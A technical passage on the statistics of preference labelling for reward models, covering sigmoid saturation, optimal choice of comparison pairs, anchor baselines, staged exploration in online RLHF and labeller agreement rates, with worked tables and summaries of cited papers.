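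The ceiling σ′(m) depends on the closest pair in the dataset, so a single toss-up makes it useless as a bound. It applies best to deliberately lopsided comparisons, such as a strong model against a weak one, where the gap shifts every margin in the same direction. Features that take only a few values can have the same effect. For example, if every feature difference is +1 or −1 and only one attribute has nonzero weight, every margin has the same size. Consistent with this, Chardon and colleagues find that with two-valued features, the estimate's behaviour is highly sensitive to the direction of the weights.

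### The curvature constant in sample-size bounds

Theorists who ask how many labels are enough need a floor on the information instead of a ceiling. If no margin exceeds x in size, the argument above runs in reverse, and J is at least σ′(x)S in every direction. The slope can be written as

σ′(x) = 1 / (2 + eˣ + e^(−x)).

Exactly this expression appears in Zhu and colleagues' bound for reward learning, where they call it γ. They assume that every feature vector has length at most L and the weight vector length at most B, and they set x = LB. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the estimated weights, measured against the spread of the feature differences S/n, is at most a constant times

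√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

apart from a small regularisation term. Coverage enters through S/n and saturation enters through γ. (A difference between two rewards can reach 2LB, and their corresponding result for rankings of several responses uses that value.)

The bound is cautious because it assumes every pair has the widest margin allowed and contains γ² where the large-sample formula would have γ. Raising x from 0 to 4 multiplies the number of labels in the bound by 200, whereas the information matrix implies a factor of at most 14. The exponential growth in such bounds is therefore a warning about the worst case, not a forecast of what a developer will spend on labels.

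*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) proves that the slope of the sigmoid between −R and R is at least 1/(3 + e^R), where R now denotes the largest margin. This improves on an earlier bound of 1/(1 + e^R)². At R = 4, the new bound is about 54 times higher and within 2% of the true minimum. The improvement comes entirely from a tighter proof, so the labels are no more informative than before.

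Other papers measure saturation with a constant κ that grows as the curve flattens. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds a learning algorithm's regret, its cumulative shortfall in reward, and the bound has an extra factor of √κ because the feedback comes as preferences. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) cites work that removes κ from the regret in logistic bandits, a simpler setting where an algorithm repeatedly picks an option and sees a yes-or-no outcome.

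One refinement is to change which pairs are compared. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, explain that the exponential term arises because the error in a reward is roughly the error in the preference probability divided by the slope of the sigmoid. An error of one percentage point corresponds to 0.04 log-odds units for a toss-up and almost 0.6 at a margin of 4. Their algorithm periodically updates the model that supplies the second response, so that the second response is not much worse than the first. It also directs exploration by the probability of winning instead of the reward. The number of labels needed then grows only polynomially with the range of rewards, which earlier researchers had suspected was impossible. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes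 a line of work that also avoids the exponential term, by minimising regret in preferences. These results leave the ceiling in place, because they depend on choosing better comparisons and a target that tolerates more error in the rewards.

### Where the approximation breaks down

Like the information about a single margin, the information matrix is local, so a large error can be easy to detect even when a small one is not. In the example with a gap of 4, if both weights were −2 instead of 0.5, labels on the (1, 1) pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a handful of them would be enough to reveal the error. The matrix also depends on the true weights, which the developer has to estimate. Liu and colleagues warn that methods for choosing pairs often rely on local approximations whose quality researchers have not fully studied for deep reward models.

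Computing standard errors from J also requires enough labels. Chardon and colleagues explain that no finite maximum likelihood estimate exists if some set of weights predicts every label correctly or, at worst, ties. The same problem arises when the vote on a single pair is unanimous. Saturated data come close to this condition. At a gap of 6, the 2,000 labels in the example should contain only three or four dissents, and there is a 45% chance that at least one kind of pair gets none. The estimate is then infinite, so the standard error of 0.61 in the table is too small. Even a finite estimate may be too large. Chen and Mazumdar present theoretical and numerical evidence that maximum likelihood overstates the length of the weight vector by an amount of order R²d/n.

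These results assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. With a lapse rate of 5%, the eigenvalues at a gap of 4 drop from 0.013 and 0.035 to 0.0026 and 0.014. The proof of the ceiling still holds if σ′(m) is replaced by the most information that any margin of at least m can give under the new response curve. But if the developer fits the wrong curve, the inverse of J no longer gives the variance of the estimate, and the weights may converge to the wrong values.

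For neural networks, researchers usually apply the matrix to the last layer and treat the earlier layers as fixed features. Zhu and colleagues state this assumption and note that developers also train the earlier layers. Shen and colleagues use the last layer to choose pairs and then retrain the whole reward model. They conjecture that this works because the features are already close to linear in the reward.

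The factor p(1 − p) does not depend on that simplification. If z lists the slopes of the margin with respect to every parameter in the network, the same derivation gives the same formula and ceiling. But a network with billions of parameters has far more unknowns than there are labels, so most eigenvalues are zero and the matrix cannot be inverted to give a standard error for each parameter.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the inversion by bounding the error in the rewards themselves. Their bound on the squared error divides by the product of two constants, one for the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood and one for how well the comparisons connect the possible responses, so saturation and poor coverage compound each other in deep networks too. Wide margins make the rewards harder to estimate, but they also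 prove that a given error in the rewards causes less loss when the best response is clearly better than its rivals, because a moderate error then seldom changes which response comes first.

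## Which comparisons reveal a tradeoff

Two responses can be evenly matched because they are nearly identical or because they have large differences that cancel out. The margin is zero either way, but a label on a nearly identical pair gives almost no information about the weights.

Suppose a reward has two attributes, completeness with weight 1 and conciseness with weight 0.5, so one point of completeness makes up for two points of conciseness. The eigenvalues of the information matrix for a single label sum to p(1 − p) times the squared length of the feature difference z. This sum is the total information shown in the table.

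| Pair | Feature difference (completeness, conciseness) | Margin | p(1 − p) | Squared length of z | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough answer against brief answer | (2, −4) | 0 | 0.25 | 20 | 5 |
| Full, tidy answer against rambling, patchy answer | (4, 2) | 5 | 0.0066 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Answer against a lightly edited copy | (0.1, −0.2) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |

A label on the thorough and brief answers carries 38 times as much information as a label on the lopsided pair, although the feature differences are equally long. It carries 400 times as much as a label on the near-copies, although labellers split evenly on both pairs. A low agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to identify a good pair. In the extreme case, comparing a response with itself gives no information.

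The lopsided pair is even less useful for learning the tradeoff than its total information suggests. Its feature difference points in the same direction as the weights, so the label gives information only about the weights' overall size and none about their ratio.

The best pair for learning a tradeoff has large differences in opposite directions that nearly cancel. Suppose the developer knows that conciseness has a weight of 0.5. The margin between the thorough and brief answers is then the tradeoff minus 2, so a hundred labels give a standard error of 0.2 for both the margin and the tradeoff. For the near-copies, the same error in the margin corresponds to an error of 4 in the tradeoff, which is too large to be useful when the true value is 2.

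### The ratio of the weights and their scale

We can plot the two weights as a point, with completeness on the horizontal axis and conciseness on the vertical axis. The point's direction and distance from the origin give the tradeoff and the scale, respectively.

A 50–50 vote on the thorough and brief answers means that 2 × (completeness weight) − 4 × (conciseness weight) = 0. The tradeoff is therefore 2, but the weights could be (1, 0.5), (2, 1) or any other point on the same line through the origin, such as (10, 5). A pair with a nonzero margin gives a line that misses the origin, and if the two lines cross, the crossing point gives both weights. With d attributes, d − 1 toss-ups with independent feature differences determine every ratio between the weights, but the developer still needs at least one pair with a nonzero margin to find their scale.

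Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, describe the same problem in market research. Conjoint analysis estimates how much buyers value each feature of a product from their judgements of whole products. When buyers rate how much better one product is than another, a questionnaire made up entirely of exact ties has a singular information matrix, so it cannot determine all the weights. The algebra carries over to preference labels. If w·z = 0 for every pair, the information matrix is S/4, and

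Sw = Σᵢ zᵢ(zᵢ·w) = 0.

The information along the direction of the weights is zero, however many pairs the developer collects.

A developer who only wants to rank responses does not need the scale. The scale matters for predicting how often labellers will prefer one response and for setting the strength of the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. It also matters for learning the tradeoff when the pairs are not exact toss-ups.

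### The best margin for learning the scale

Suppose the developer can move two responses apart along the reward direction, so that each attribute's difference grows in proportion to its weight. As the responses move apart, the outcome becomes more predictable, but the margin also responds more strongly to a change in scale. If s multiplies all the weights and its true value is 1, a pair with margin t has margin st. The information in one label about s is

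t²σ′(t).

This is zero at t = 0, because a toss-up remains a toss-up at any scale. It also approaches zero at very large t, because σ′(t) shrinks exponentially while t² grows only quadratically. Setting the derivative to zero gives

t(2σ(t) − 1) = 2,

which has its positive solution at t ≈ 2.4. The better response then wins about 92% of the time.

| Margin | Probability that the better response wins | Information per label about the scale | Standard error of the scale, 1,000 labels |
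|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | infinite |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 7% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 5% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.283 | 6% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.089 | 11% |

The peak is broad. Any margin between about 1.6 and 3.4, corresponding to win probabilities from 83% to 97%, gives at least 80% of the maximum. A margin of 4 still gives 64%, although a label at that margin provides only 7% as much information about the margin itself as a label on a toss-up.

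Careless labelling makes wide margins less informative. If labellers answer 5% of pairs at random, the best margin falls to about 2.1, where the better response gets 87% of the votes. At a margin of 5, the information about the scale falls from 0.166 to 0.033, because most votes for the worse response are now mistakes.

### Learning the tradeoff and the scale together

In the sleep example, a developer could estimate both weights by comparing the full answer, which scores 4 on detail and 1 on caution, with a series of answers that each score 1 on detail but become steadily more cautious. With the original weights of 0.8 for detail and 1.2 for caution, the results would be as follows.

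| Caution score of the other answer | Feature difference (detail, caution) | Margin | Full answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 2.4 | 92% |
| 2 | (3, −1) | 1.2 | 77% |
| 3 | (3, −2) | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | (3, −3) | −1.2 | 23% |
| 5 | (3, −4) | −2.4 | 8% |

The vote crosses 50% when two extra points of caution offset three points of detail, so one point of caution is worth 3/2 = 1.5 points of detail. The scale comes from how quickly the vote changes on either side of that crossing.

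One of these comparisons is enough to determine the tradeoff only if it lands exactly on the crossing. A 77% vote on the (3, −1) pair fits the true weights, but it also fits weights of 1.2 and 2.4, with a tradeoff of 2, or weights of 0.5 and 0.3, with a tradeoff of 0.6. To convert this vote into a tradeoff, the developer also needs to know the scale.

D-optimality is a standard rule for dividing labels among such comparisons. It maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which is the product of its eigenvalues. Suppose half the labels are at margin t and half at −t. The determinant is then proportional to (tσ′(t))², which peaks where

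t(2σ(t) − 1) = 1.

The solution is t ≈ 1.54, so the full answer should win 82.4% of the labels in one half and 17.6% in the other. To achieve this, the developer would make the other answer more cautious by about 0.7 points in half the comparisons and 3.3 points in the rest. This is the classical D-optimal design for a logistic curve with unknown position and steepness. Its margins are smaller than 2.4 because the developer also wants to know where the curve crosses 50%, and labels near the crossing are best for locating it.

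If the developer cared only about the tradeoff and already knew the crossing point, putting every label there would be better. The D-optimal design needs about 1.7 times as many labels to estimate the crossing point equally well, but it also estimates the scale, with a standard error of about 17% from 100 labels, and it still works if the initial guess is somewhat wrong.

"Always aim for 50–50" is wrong as a general rule. Stanford's course materials derive it for a test with one unknown ability, where a harder question changes the margin but not how strongly the margin depends on ability. When a developer moves two responses apart, the feature difference changes too. If every comparison in a dataset is a toss-up, the information matrix has a determinant of zero. Its smallest eigenvalue is also zero, so the dataset fails E-optimality, which maximises that eigenvalue. In a two-dimensional simulation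 by Shen and colleagues, choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes mostly produced comparisons along contours of equal reward.

The rule becomes more accurate as the number of attributes grows. Suppose pairs can differ by a fixed amount in every direction that leaves the reward unchanged, while the developer sets the margin freely. With d weights, the D-optimal margin solves

t(2σ(t) − 1) = 2/d.

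The better response should win 92% of the time with one weight, 82% with two, 66% with ten and just under 51% with 4,096. A reward with d weights has one scale to learn but d − 1 ratios, so the ratios dominate the determinant as d grows. For a reward with many attributes, most pairs should be close to 50–50, as long as the two responses in each pair differ substantially and a few pairs have wider margins.

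### What designers of choice surveys learned

Discrete choice surveys ask people to choose between hypothetical products or policies that differ in listed attributes such as price. Researchers often use them to measure a tradeoff, for example how much people would pay for an extra feature. The manual for the survey-design program Ngene (ChoiceMetrics, 2024) notes that researchers often care mainly about the ratio of two weights. It recommends checking the predicted choice probabilities, because an efficient design is hard to find when one option tends to dominate.

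Researchers traditionally designed these surveys by assuming every weight was zero, which makes every comparison a predicted toss-up. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, instead started with reasonable guesses for the weights and adjusted the options to bring their predicted appeal closer together, which they call utility balance. Across five survey designs, this reduced the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10–50%. The gains were smaller but still substantial when the initial guesses were badly wrong.

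Huber and Zwerina trade utility balance off against three other principles. Orthogonality means that attributes vary independently, level balance means that each attribute value appears equally often, and minimal overlap means that competing options share as few values as possible. Minimal overlap rules out the near-copies in the three-pair example. Hauser and Toubia report that one of Huber and Zwerina's improved designs balanced 11 of 15 pairs, compared with none in the orthogonal design, and that adjustments of this kind improved efficiency by 33%. Hauser and Toubia approve of leaving the other four pairs unbalanced.

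Hauser and Toubia also prove that, for one standard measure of efficiency, the best choice questions become more balanced as people answer more accurately. That makes sense, because when people answer more consistently, the same difference in quality produces a wider log-odds margin and saturates sooner.

Utility balance can also bias estimates. Hauser and Toubia show this for a popular program that asked people to rate how much they preferred one product over another. The program used each person's earlier answers to choose questions that looked close to a tie. Some looked close only because of errors in those answers, so the program systematically underestimated the differences it asked about. In a simulated survey about laptop bags, it overestimated the smallest weight by 18% and the largest by 12%. The feature with the largest weight was worth $150 to buyers, but the program estimated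 $142. Hauser and Toubia did not find this relative bias in an adaptive method that asked for choices instead of ratings, so the result does not justify rejecting balanced preference pairs.

*Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments* (Kanninen, 2002) derives D-optimal surveys that look much like standard ones, except that the researcher adjusts one attribute to set the choice probabilities. In the series of sleep answers, that attribute is caution. A price is easy to adjust because it can take almost any value. *Design optimality in multi-factor generalized linear models* (Großmann, Graßhoff and colleagues, 2007) studies designs with one such unrestricted attribute. A response's caution is harder to adjust because rewriting an answer usually changes its length and tone too.

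The best design depends on the unknown weights because the information matrix does. Graßhoff and Schwabe (2006), in *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model*, show that the structure of the best design changes substantially with the true values. They propose maximin designs, which aim to stay efficient even in the worst case.

Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Saturated Optimal Designs for the Bradley–Terry Model*, extend this work to four or more alternatives, each with its own score instead of shared attribute weights. Their four-alternative case also covers responses that combine two attributes at two levels, such as thorough or brief and cautious or direct, if the attributes can interact. When all four responses are equally good, the best design divides the labels equally among the six possible pairs. As the scores spread out,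 it drops the most lopsided pairs, until only three remain and each response is compared with its nearest neighbours. In one example, using all six pairs equally requires up to twice as many labels in the limit of very large differences. ("Saturated" in their title means that a design uses only as many pairs as there are unknowns.)

For responses whose scores are equally spaced, Kahle and colleagues' condition implies that comparing only neighbours is D-optimal once neighbours are more than about 1.06 log-odds units apart. The better neighbour then wins at least 74% of the time, so the best available comparisons can be well away from 50–50. They suggest running a small screening experiment to estimate the scores before choosing the final design.

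### Turning the result into response pairs

To measure how labellers weigh completeness against conciseness, a developer might pair an answer that has several examples and exceptions with one that gives the main point in two sentences. Both should be correct. If the brief answer contained a factual error, most labellers might reject it for the error rather than its length. The developer can include other pairs to estimate how much accuracy matters to labellers.

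To see how labellers weigh helpfulness against caution, the developer could compare an answer that gives specific instructions with one that gives fewer instructions but explains the risks and when to seek help. Neither answer should be a flat refusal or dangerously careless, since that would probably widen the margin too much. The developer can check the votes on a small first batch and, if they are lopsided, make one response slightly more or less cautious.

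Sampling two responses from the same language model under the same instructions is a less reliable way to get close margins. The responses may be near-copies, like the (0.1, −0.2) pair. Asking for one thorough answer and one short one is more likely to produce large differences that cancel.

The attribute differences within a pair can be too large for the simple reward model, which assumes that each extra point of completeness is worth the same. The first useful example in an answer is probably worth more than the tenth, so comparing a two-sentence answer with a ten-page one would measure an average exchange rate over a range the developer may not care about. Labellers may also find such choices tiring or make more mistakes on them. Smaller differences give a more relevant tradeoff, but if every attribute difference in a toss-up pair is halved, the developer needs four times as many labels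 for the same precision.

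## Comparing good answers through a weak one

Developers often need to rank many good responses, and labelling every pair quickly becomes expensive. A cheaper method is to compare each response with one fixed baseline and rank the responses by how often they win. This works badly if the baseline is so poor that every good response beats it almost every time.

Suppose two good answers to the sleep question have margins of 4 and 5 over a response that breaks off halfway. The first answer beats the broken response 98.2% of the time and the second beats it 99.3% of the time. The developer needs about 760 labels for each answer before this difference reaches two standard errors. Labellers will prefer the broken response to the first answer about 14 times and to the second about 5 times, so the result depends on fewer than 20 of the 1,520 labels. If labellers compare the two good answers directly,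 the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 labels are enough to distinguish that from 50%.

The table gives the same calculation for other baselines. The two answers are always 1 log-odds unit apart.

| Margins over the baseline | Win rates against the baseline | Labels needed for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 38% and 62% | 31 |
| 1 and 2 | 73% and 88% | 54 |
| 2 and 3 | 88% and 95% | 117 |
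| 4 and 5 | 98.2% and 99.3% | 760 |
| 6 and 7 | 99.75% and 99.91% | 5,500 |

Even with a baseline halfway between the two answers, the developer needs 62 labels in total, about four times as many as for a direct comparison, because they have to split the labels between two comparisons and the errors from both add up. A baseline much better than both answers causes the same problem as one much worse.

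Careless labelling makes comparing answers through a weak baseline even less efficient. If labellers answer 5% of pairs at random, and two good answers beat the baseline by margins of 4 and 5, the developer needs about 2,460 labels for each answer, whereas comparing the two directly takes 17.

Several popular benchmarks for language models compare each model with a fixed baseline, called an anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as anchors on 750 prompts. Five language models judged every pair of models, making more than 850,000 judgements in total. The study then checked how closely the ranking from each anchor matched the ranking from all pairs.

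The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave almost no evidence about how the other models compared. Two models received different verdicts on only 45% of prompts when o3 was the anchor, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a model that wins 55% of these informative prompts would take about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 and 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark contains.

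These judges were language models, and their all-pairs rankings agreed only moderately with rankings based on human votes. The result still fits the arithmetic well. It also means that developers have to replace a good anchor with a stronger one as the models they compare improve.

### How small errors in a probability grow

To estimate the margin between two good answers from a weak baseline, the developer converts each win rate into a margin and subtracts. The conversion magnifies errors:

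reward error ≈ probability error / σ′(Δ).

At wide margins σ′(Δ) is close to e^(−Δ), so a fixed error in the probability produces a reward error that grows as e^Δ. This formula is a linear approximation, and in the tail, overstating the win rate shifts the estimated margin more than understating it by the same amount. At a margin of 5, overstating the win rate by half a percentage point raises the estimate to 6.4, while understating it by half a point lowers the estimate to 4.4.

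Random error from a limited number of labels grows only as e^(Δ/2), because the standard error of a win rate shrinks as the margin widens. The full factor of e^Δ applies to probability errors that don't shrink in the tail. Lapses can cause these errors, and so can a model that is too simple or stops training early.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how such an error passes from one pair to another. Let a be the probability that response A beats a baseline K, and c the probability that K beats response B. The Bradley–Terry model then fixes the probability that A beats B:

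P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + (1 − a)(1 − c) / (ac)).

This is the same as multiplying the odds, or adding the margins. Differentiating with respect to a gives the sensitivity of the prediction:

c(1 − c) / (a + c − 2ac − 1)².

The sensitivity also equals the sigmoid's slope at the margin between A and B divided by its slope at the margin between A and K. It is large when A and B are close and both are far from K. If A's margin over K is 5 and B's is 4, the sensitivity is about 30, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in A's win rate against K shifts A's predicted win rate against B by about 3 percentage points.

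Xu and Kankanhalli work out exactly when the sensitivity exceeds a chosen number M above 1. One way is for c to be below 1/(1 + M) while a is above

1 − (√((1/c − 1)/M) − 1) / (1/c − 2).

For example, if B beats the baseline 98% of the time, the sensitivity exceeds 20 once A beats the baseline more than 98.8% of the time. The sensitivity can also be this high when the baseline nearly always beats both A and B.

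Their formula for the size of these regions gives a sensitivity above 2 in about 7% of all possible combinations of a and c, and above 10 in about 0.3%. High sensitivity would therefore be rare if comparisons were spread evenly over all combinations. But a developer who only compares good answers with a bad baseline puts nearly every comparison in a sensitive region.

In Xu and Kankanhalli's main example, a is 0.99 and c is 0.02 in the training data. Two models trained on that data learn the same c but slightly different values of a, 0.9999 and 0.9801. According to the paper, the first model gives A a 96% chance of beating B and the second gives it 50%. The 50% figure is correct, but the paper's formula gives 99.5% for the first model, so the gap is larger than reported.

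### What this implies for trained models

The composition formula is exact for any model that gives each response a score and applies the sigmoid to the difference between two scores. Whether the instability matters in practice depends on the errors that training produces. Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.9801 look similar, but they correspond to log-odds margins of 9.2 and 3.9. An error of 5.3 in the margin between A and the baseline carries over to the margin between A and B without being magnified.

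Errors of this size barely change the training loss. If the true probability is 0.99, a model that predicts 0.9999 has an average loss only 0.036 higher per label than one that predicts 0.99. For a prediction of 0.9801, the difference is 0.003. A developer who checks only how well the model fits the baseline comparisons could easily miss both errors.

Xu and Kankanhalli tested for the effect by training language models with direct preference optimisation on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. The second beat the third in anywhere from 0 to 100% of theirs, depending on the dataset, and no sample compared the first with the third. The models' stated preferences sometimes changed from near 0 to near 1 after modest changes in the data. They changed more gradually when the first animal beat the second in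 only 50% of comparisons.

This is suggestive, but some of the large swings happened where the formula does not predict high sensitivity. The researchers suggest that the models' existing biases and difficulties in training may explain these swings. A language model's stated preferences also don't have to follow the composition formula, because the model doesn't answer by looking up a score for each animal.

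Another example comes from a 70-billion-parameter reward model built by Nvidia. A user asks how to make someone ill with poison, and one reply asks why the user wants to know. The reward model gives this reply a 99.9% chance of beating a long, harmful answer. Adding a sentence that expresses reluctance lowers the chance to 98.2%. Against a shorter harmful answer, the same addition lowers it from 95% to 44%, so the reward model prefers a harmful answer to a mild refusal.

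One extra sentence lowered the score by more than 3 log-odds units. This is a real failure, but it doesn't test the composition formula, which every model of this kind satisfies automatically. The researchers rewrote responses until they found such a case, and they don't show that lopsided training labels caused the drop.

Reward models differ in how often they make extreme predictions. On 8,552 test pairs from a public dataset, the Nvidia model gave the human-preferred response at least a 99% chance of winning in 21% of pairs, while a smaller reward model did so in 2%.

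Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept less robust predictions or weaken the strongest preferences. A developer who can choose the comparisons can instead label A against B directly.

### Raising the baseline in steps

The weak-baseline problem also arises during training. In each round of online preference learning, a language model writes new responses, labellers compare them, and the developer updates the model. Some algorithms take one response from the current model and the other from the model as it was before this training began. Chen and colleagues argue that such algorithms are bound to perform poorly. As the current model improves, it wins almost every comparison even if its responses are far from the best available, and the labels stop showing how to improve it.

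Raising the baseline in steps reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose a developer wants to measure a distance of 10 log-odds units between a poor response and an excellent one, with a standard error of 0.5. Comparing the two directly takes about 88,000 labels. If the developer instead adds three intermediate responses spaced 2.5 units apart, makes four comparisons and sums the margins, the total is about 910 labels.

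If n labels are divided equally among steps of size s, the variance of the estimated distance D is

D² / (n s²σ′(s)).

The best step is about 2.4, where s²σ′(s) peaks, which is also the best margin for learning the scale of the weights. With steps of this size, the number of labels grows with the square of the distance instead of exponentially. But the developer doesn't have the intermediate responses at the start.

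SE-POPO, the algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose, creates them by training. It runs in stages, each with a fixed comparison model. In the first stage, this is the starting model. Within a stage, labellers repeatedly compare a response from the model in training with one from the comparison model, and the algorithm updates the model in training after each label. The trained model then becomes the comparison model for the next stage.

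#### The preference-based bonus

A model that only repeats its best responses so far may never find better ones. Earlier algorithms address this with an exploration bonus. They choose the reward function that maximises the log-likelihood of the labels plus a multiple of the highest reward a model could get under that function, after subtracting the penalty for moving away from its starting point. This favours optimistic reward estimates for responses with few labels, so the model tries them.

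SE-POPO replaces the reward in this bonus with a probability. It maximises

log-likelihood of the labels + α × (average probability of beating the comparison model),

where α sets the strength of the bonus. A probability cannot exceed 1, so guessing that a response is 20 units better than the comparison earns hardly more than guessing that it is 5 units better.

Chen and colleagues prove that the total shortfall in win probability over T rounds grows roughly as √(dT), where d is the number of features, plus a term for the penalty, with no exponential factor. But when responses are compared against a weak one, a small shortfall in win probability can correspond to a large shortfall in reward. A response with a margin of 4 over the weak one already wins 98.2% of the time, so the best possible response can win less than two percentage points more often, however much higher its reward is.

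#### From probability back to reward

A lemma covers the case where the comparison is good enough. Let y be the model's response, y′ the comparison response and y\* the best response to the prompt, and let R be the range of possible rewards. If y is at most 1 unit better than y′, then

reward(y\*) − reward(y) ≤ 20R × [P(y\* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

Under the condition, y is at most 1 unit better than its comparison, so it wins at most 73% of the time, which the proof rounds up to 75%. If y\* wins at least 80% of the time, the two win rates differ by at least 1/20, and the inequality holds because the rewards cannot differ by more than R. A similar argument covers the case where y wins less than 45% of the time. In every other case, both margins lie between −0.5 and 1.5, where the sigmoid is steep enough that converting a difference in probability into a difference in reward does not magnify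 it much.

The early stages don't meet the lemma's condition, because the starting model may be almost R units worse than the best response. They can still make progress. The best response beats a weak comparison almost every time, and the trained model must come close to that win rate, so it must be better than the comparison by at least a constant amount. After about R stages, the comparison model is usually within 1 unit of the best response, and the lemma applies.

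The final bound says that SE-POPO comes within ε of the best average reward, with probability at least 1 − δ, after about

d R⁷ log(N/δ) / ε²

labels, apart from logarithmic factors, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The theorem requires a very weak penalty for leaving the starting model. It also assumes that win probabilities are linear in the features, although an appendix relaxes this.

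A polynomial in R is a large theoretical improvement over an exponential, but an exponent of 7 is high. Ignoring constants, R⁷ exceeds e^R until R reaches about 22, and exceeds e^(2R) until R reaches about 6.6. The bound is therefore good evidence that the exponential dependence is avoidable, but a poor guide to how many labels a developer would save at ordinary reward ranges.

### What the experiments tested

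Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using labels from a reward model instead of people. They compared SE-POPO with iterative direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no exploration bonus, and with XPO, which has a reward-based one.

| Measure after three rounds | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts | 72.37% | 73.01% | 73.33% |
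| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 36.10 | 38.23 | 40.12 |
| MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO came first on each measure, but on the held-out prompts it led DPO by less than one percentage point. The experiments used a simplified version of the algorithm, which drew both responses from the current model and omitted part of the bonus because it was too slow to compute. The three methods differed only in their training objectives, so the table doesn't test the staged comparison model.

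A separate experiment tested the choice of comparison more directly. It used ordinary iterative DPO and drew the second response from either the current model or the starting model. After two rounds, the win rates against the starting model were almost identical, at 86.95% and 86.83%. After three, drawing from the current model did better, at 91.24% compared with 89.44%. The average rewards printed for the third round favour the starting model instead, but they contradict the paper's text and appear to be swapped. The third-round difference in win rates is in the direction the theory predicts, but two percentage points in one experiment don't prove the theory.

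### Later work on choosing the comparison

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that comparing against a fixed weak model can delay learning exponentially, so the problem is not just an artefact of loose bounds. Their example has three responses with rewards of 0, r and r − 2, and a starting model that almost always gives the worst one. The algorithm compares the current model's response with one from the starting model. If r is 10, the best response loses to the worst about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the second-best loses about once in 3,000. Until one of those rare losses occurs, the labels barely distinguish the two good responses.

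If the starting model gives the good responses rarely enough, the algorithm has at least a 1/64 chance of staying at least 0.01 below the best achievable score for up to e^r/2 rounds, or about 11,000 if r is 10. Both the probability and the loss are small, so the example shows that long delays are possible, but not that they are typical.

Drawing both responses from the current model can also fail. In another example from Li and Yan, one response is good and two are equally poor. An existing algorithm called VPO keeps sampling the poor responses because its estimates of how they compare with the good one are uncertain. It then mostly compares the poor responses with each other, and these close comparisons do not reduce that uncertainty. With probability at least 16%, this continues for a number of rounds that is exponential in the ratio of the reward range to the strength of the penalty.

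To fix this, they compare the current model with the one from the previous round and measure uncertainty relative to the current model. The comparison model therefore improves every round, whereas SE-POPO changes it only between stages. Total regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is the strength of the penalty, so it is close to √T when β is small. With no penalty, regret also depends only mildly on the reward range, growing with at most its 1.5 power. However, the proof covers only a finite list of possible responses to a single prompt, and the bound grows with up to the square of the number of responses, which is enormous for a language model.

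The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now includes this refinement and warns that a fixed point of comparison can hinder exploration. Its regret bound for VPO contains the factor exp(2r + r/β), where r is again the largest reward, so a weak penalty loosens the bound even when the reward range is modest.

Exponential factors also remain in recent work on algorithms that use no exploration bonus. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but the bound includes a factor of e^η, where η increases as the penalty for leaving the starting model weakens. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes another term from the Bradley–Terry bound but keeps a factor of e^(2η). Saturation is probably not the main cause here, because the 2025 paper has the same factor in its result for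 general preferences, which don't have to follow a sigmoid.

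## Agreement, filtering and training in human preference datasets

Nobody can observe the true margin between two responses, but many teams give the same pair to several labellers and publish how often they agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a label is half the disagreement rate. This also holds on average across a dataset, so a published agreement rate roughly indicates how saturated the labels are.

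### How often labellers agree

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers comparing summaries of Reddit posts agreed with each other 72% of the time. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, on rankings from about 40 contractors. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), each contractor ranked four to nine responses at once, so one ranking supplied 6 to 36 comparisons. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and whose labels OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time.

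Agreement depends on what people compare. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when a person wrote one and a weaker model wrote the other. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data and tests it in Chinese, reports nearly 80% human agreement on 300 samples.

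| Labellers and material | Agreement | Implied information per label | Compared with a toss-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, two summaries from one model | 65% | 0.175 | 70% |
| Labellers, summaries used for training | 72% | 0.140 | 56% |
| InstructGPT, training labellers | 72.6% | 0.137 | 55% |
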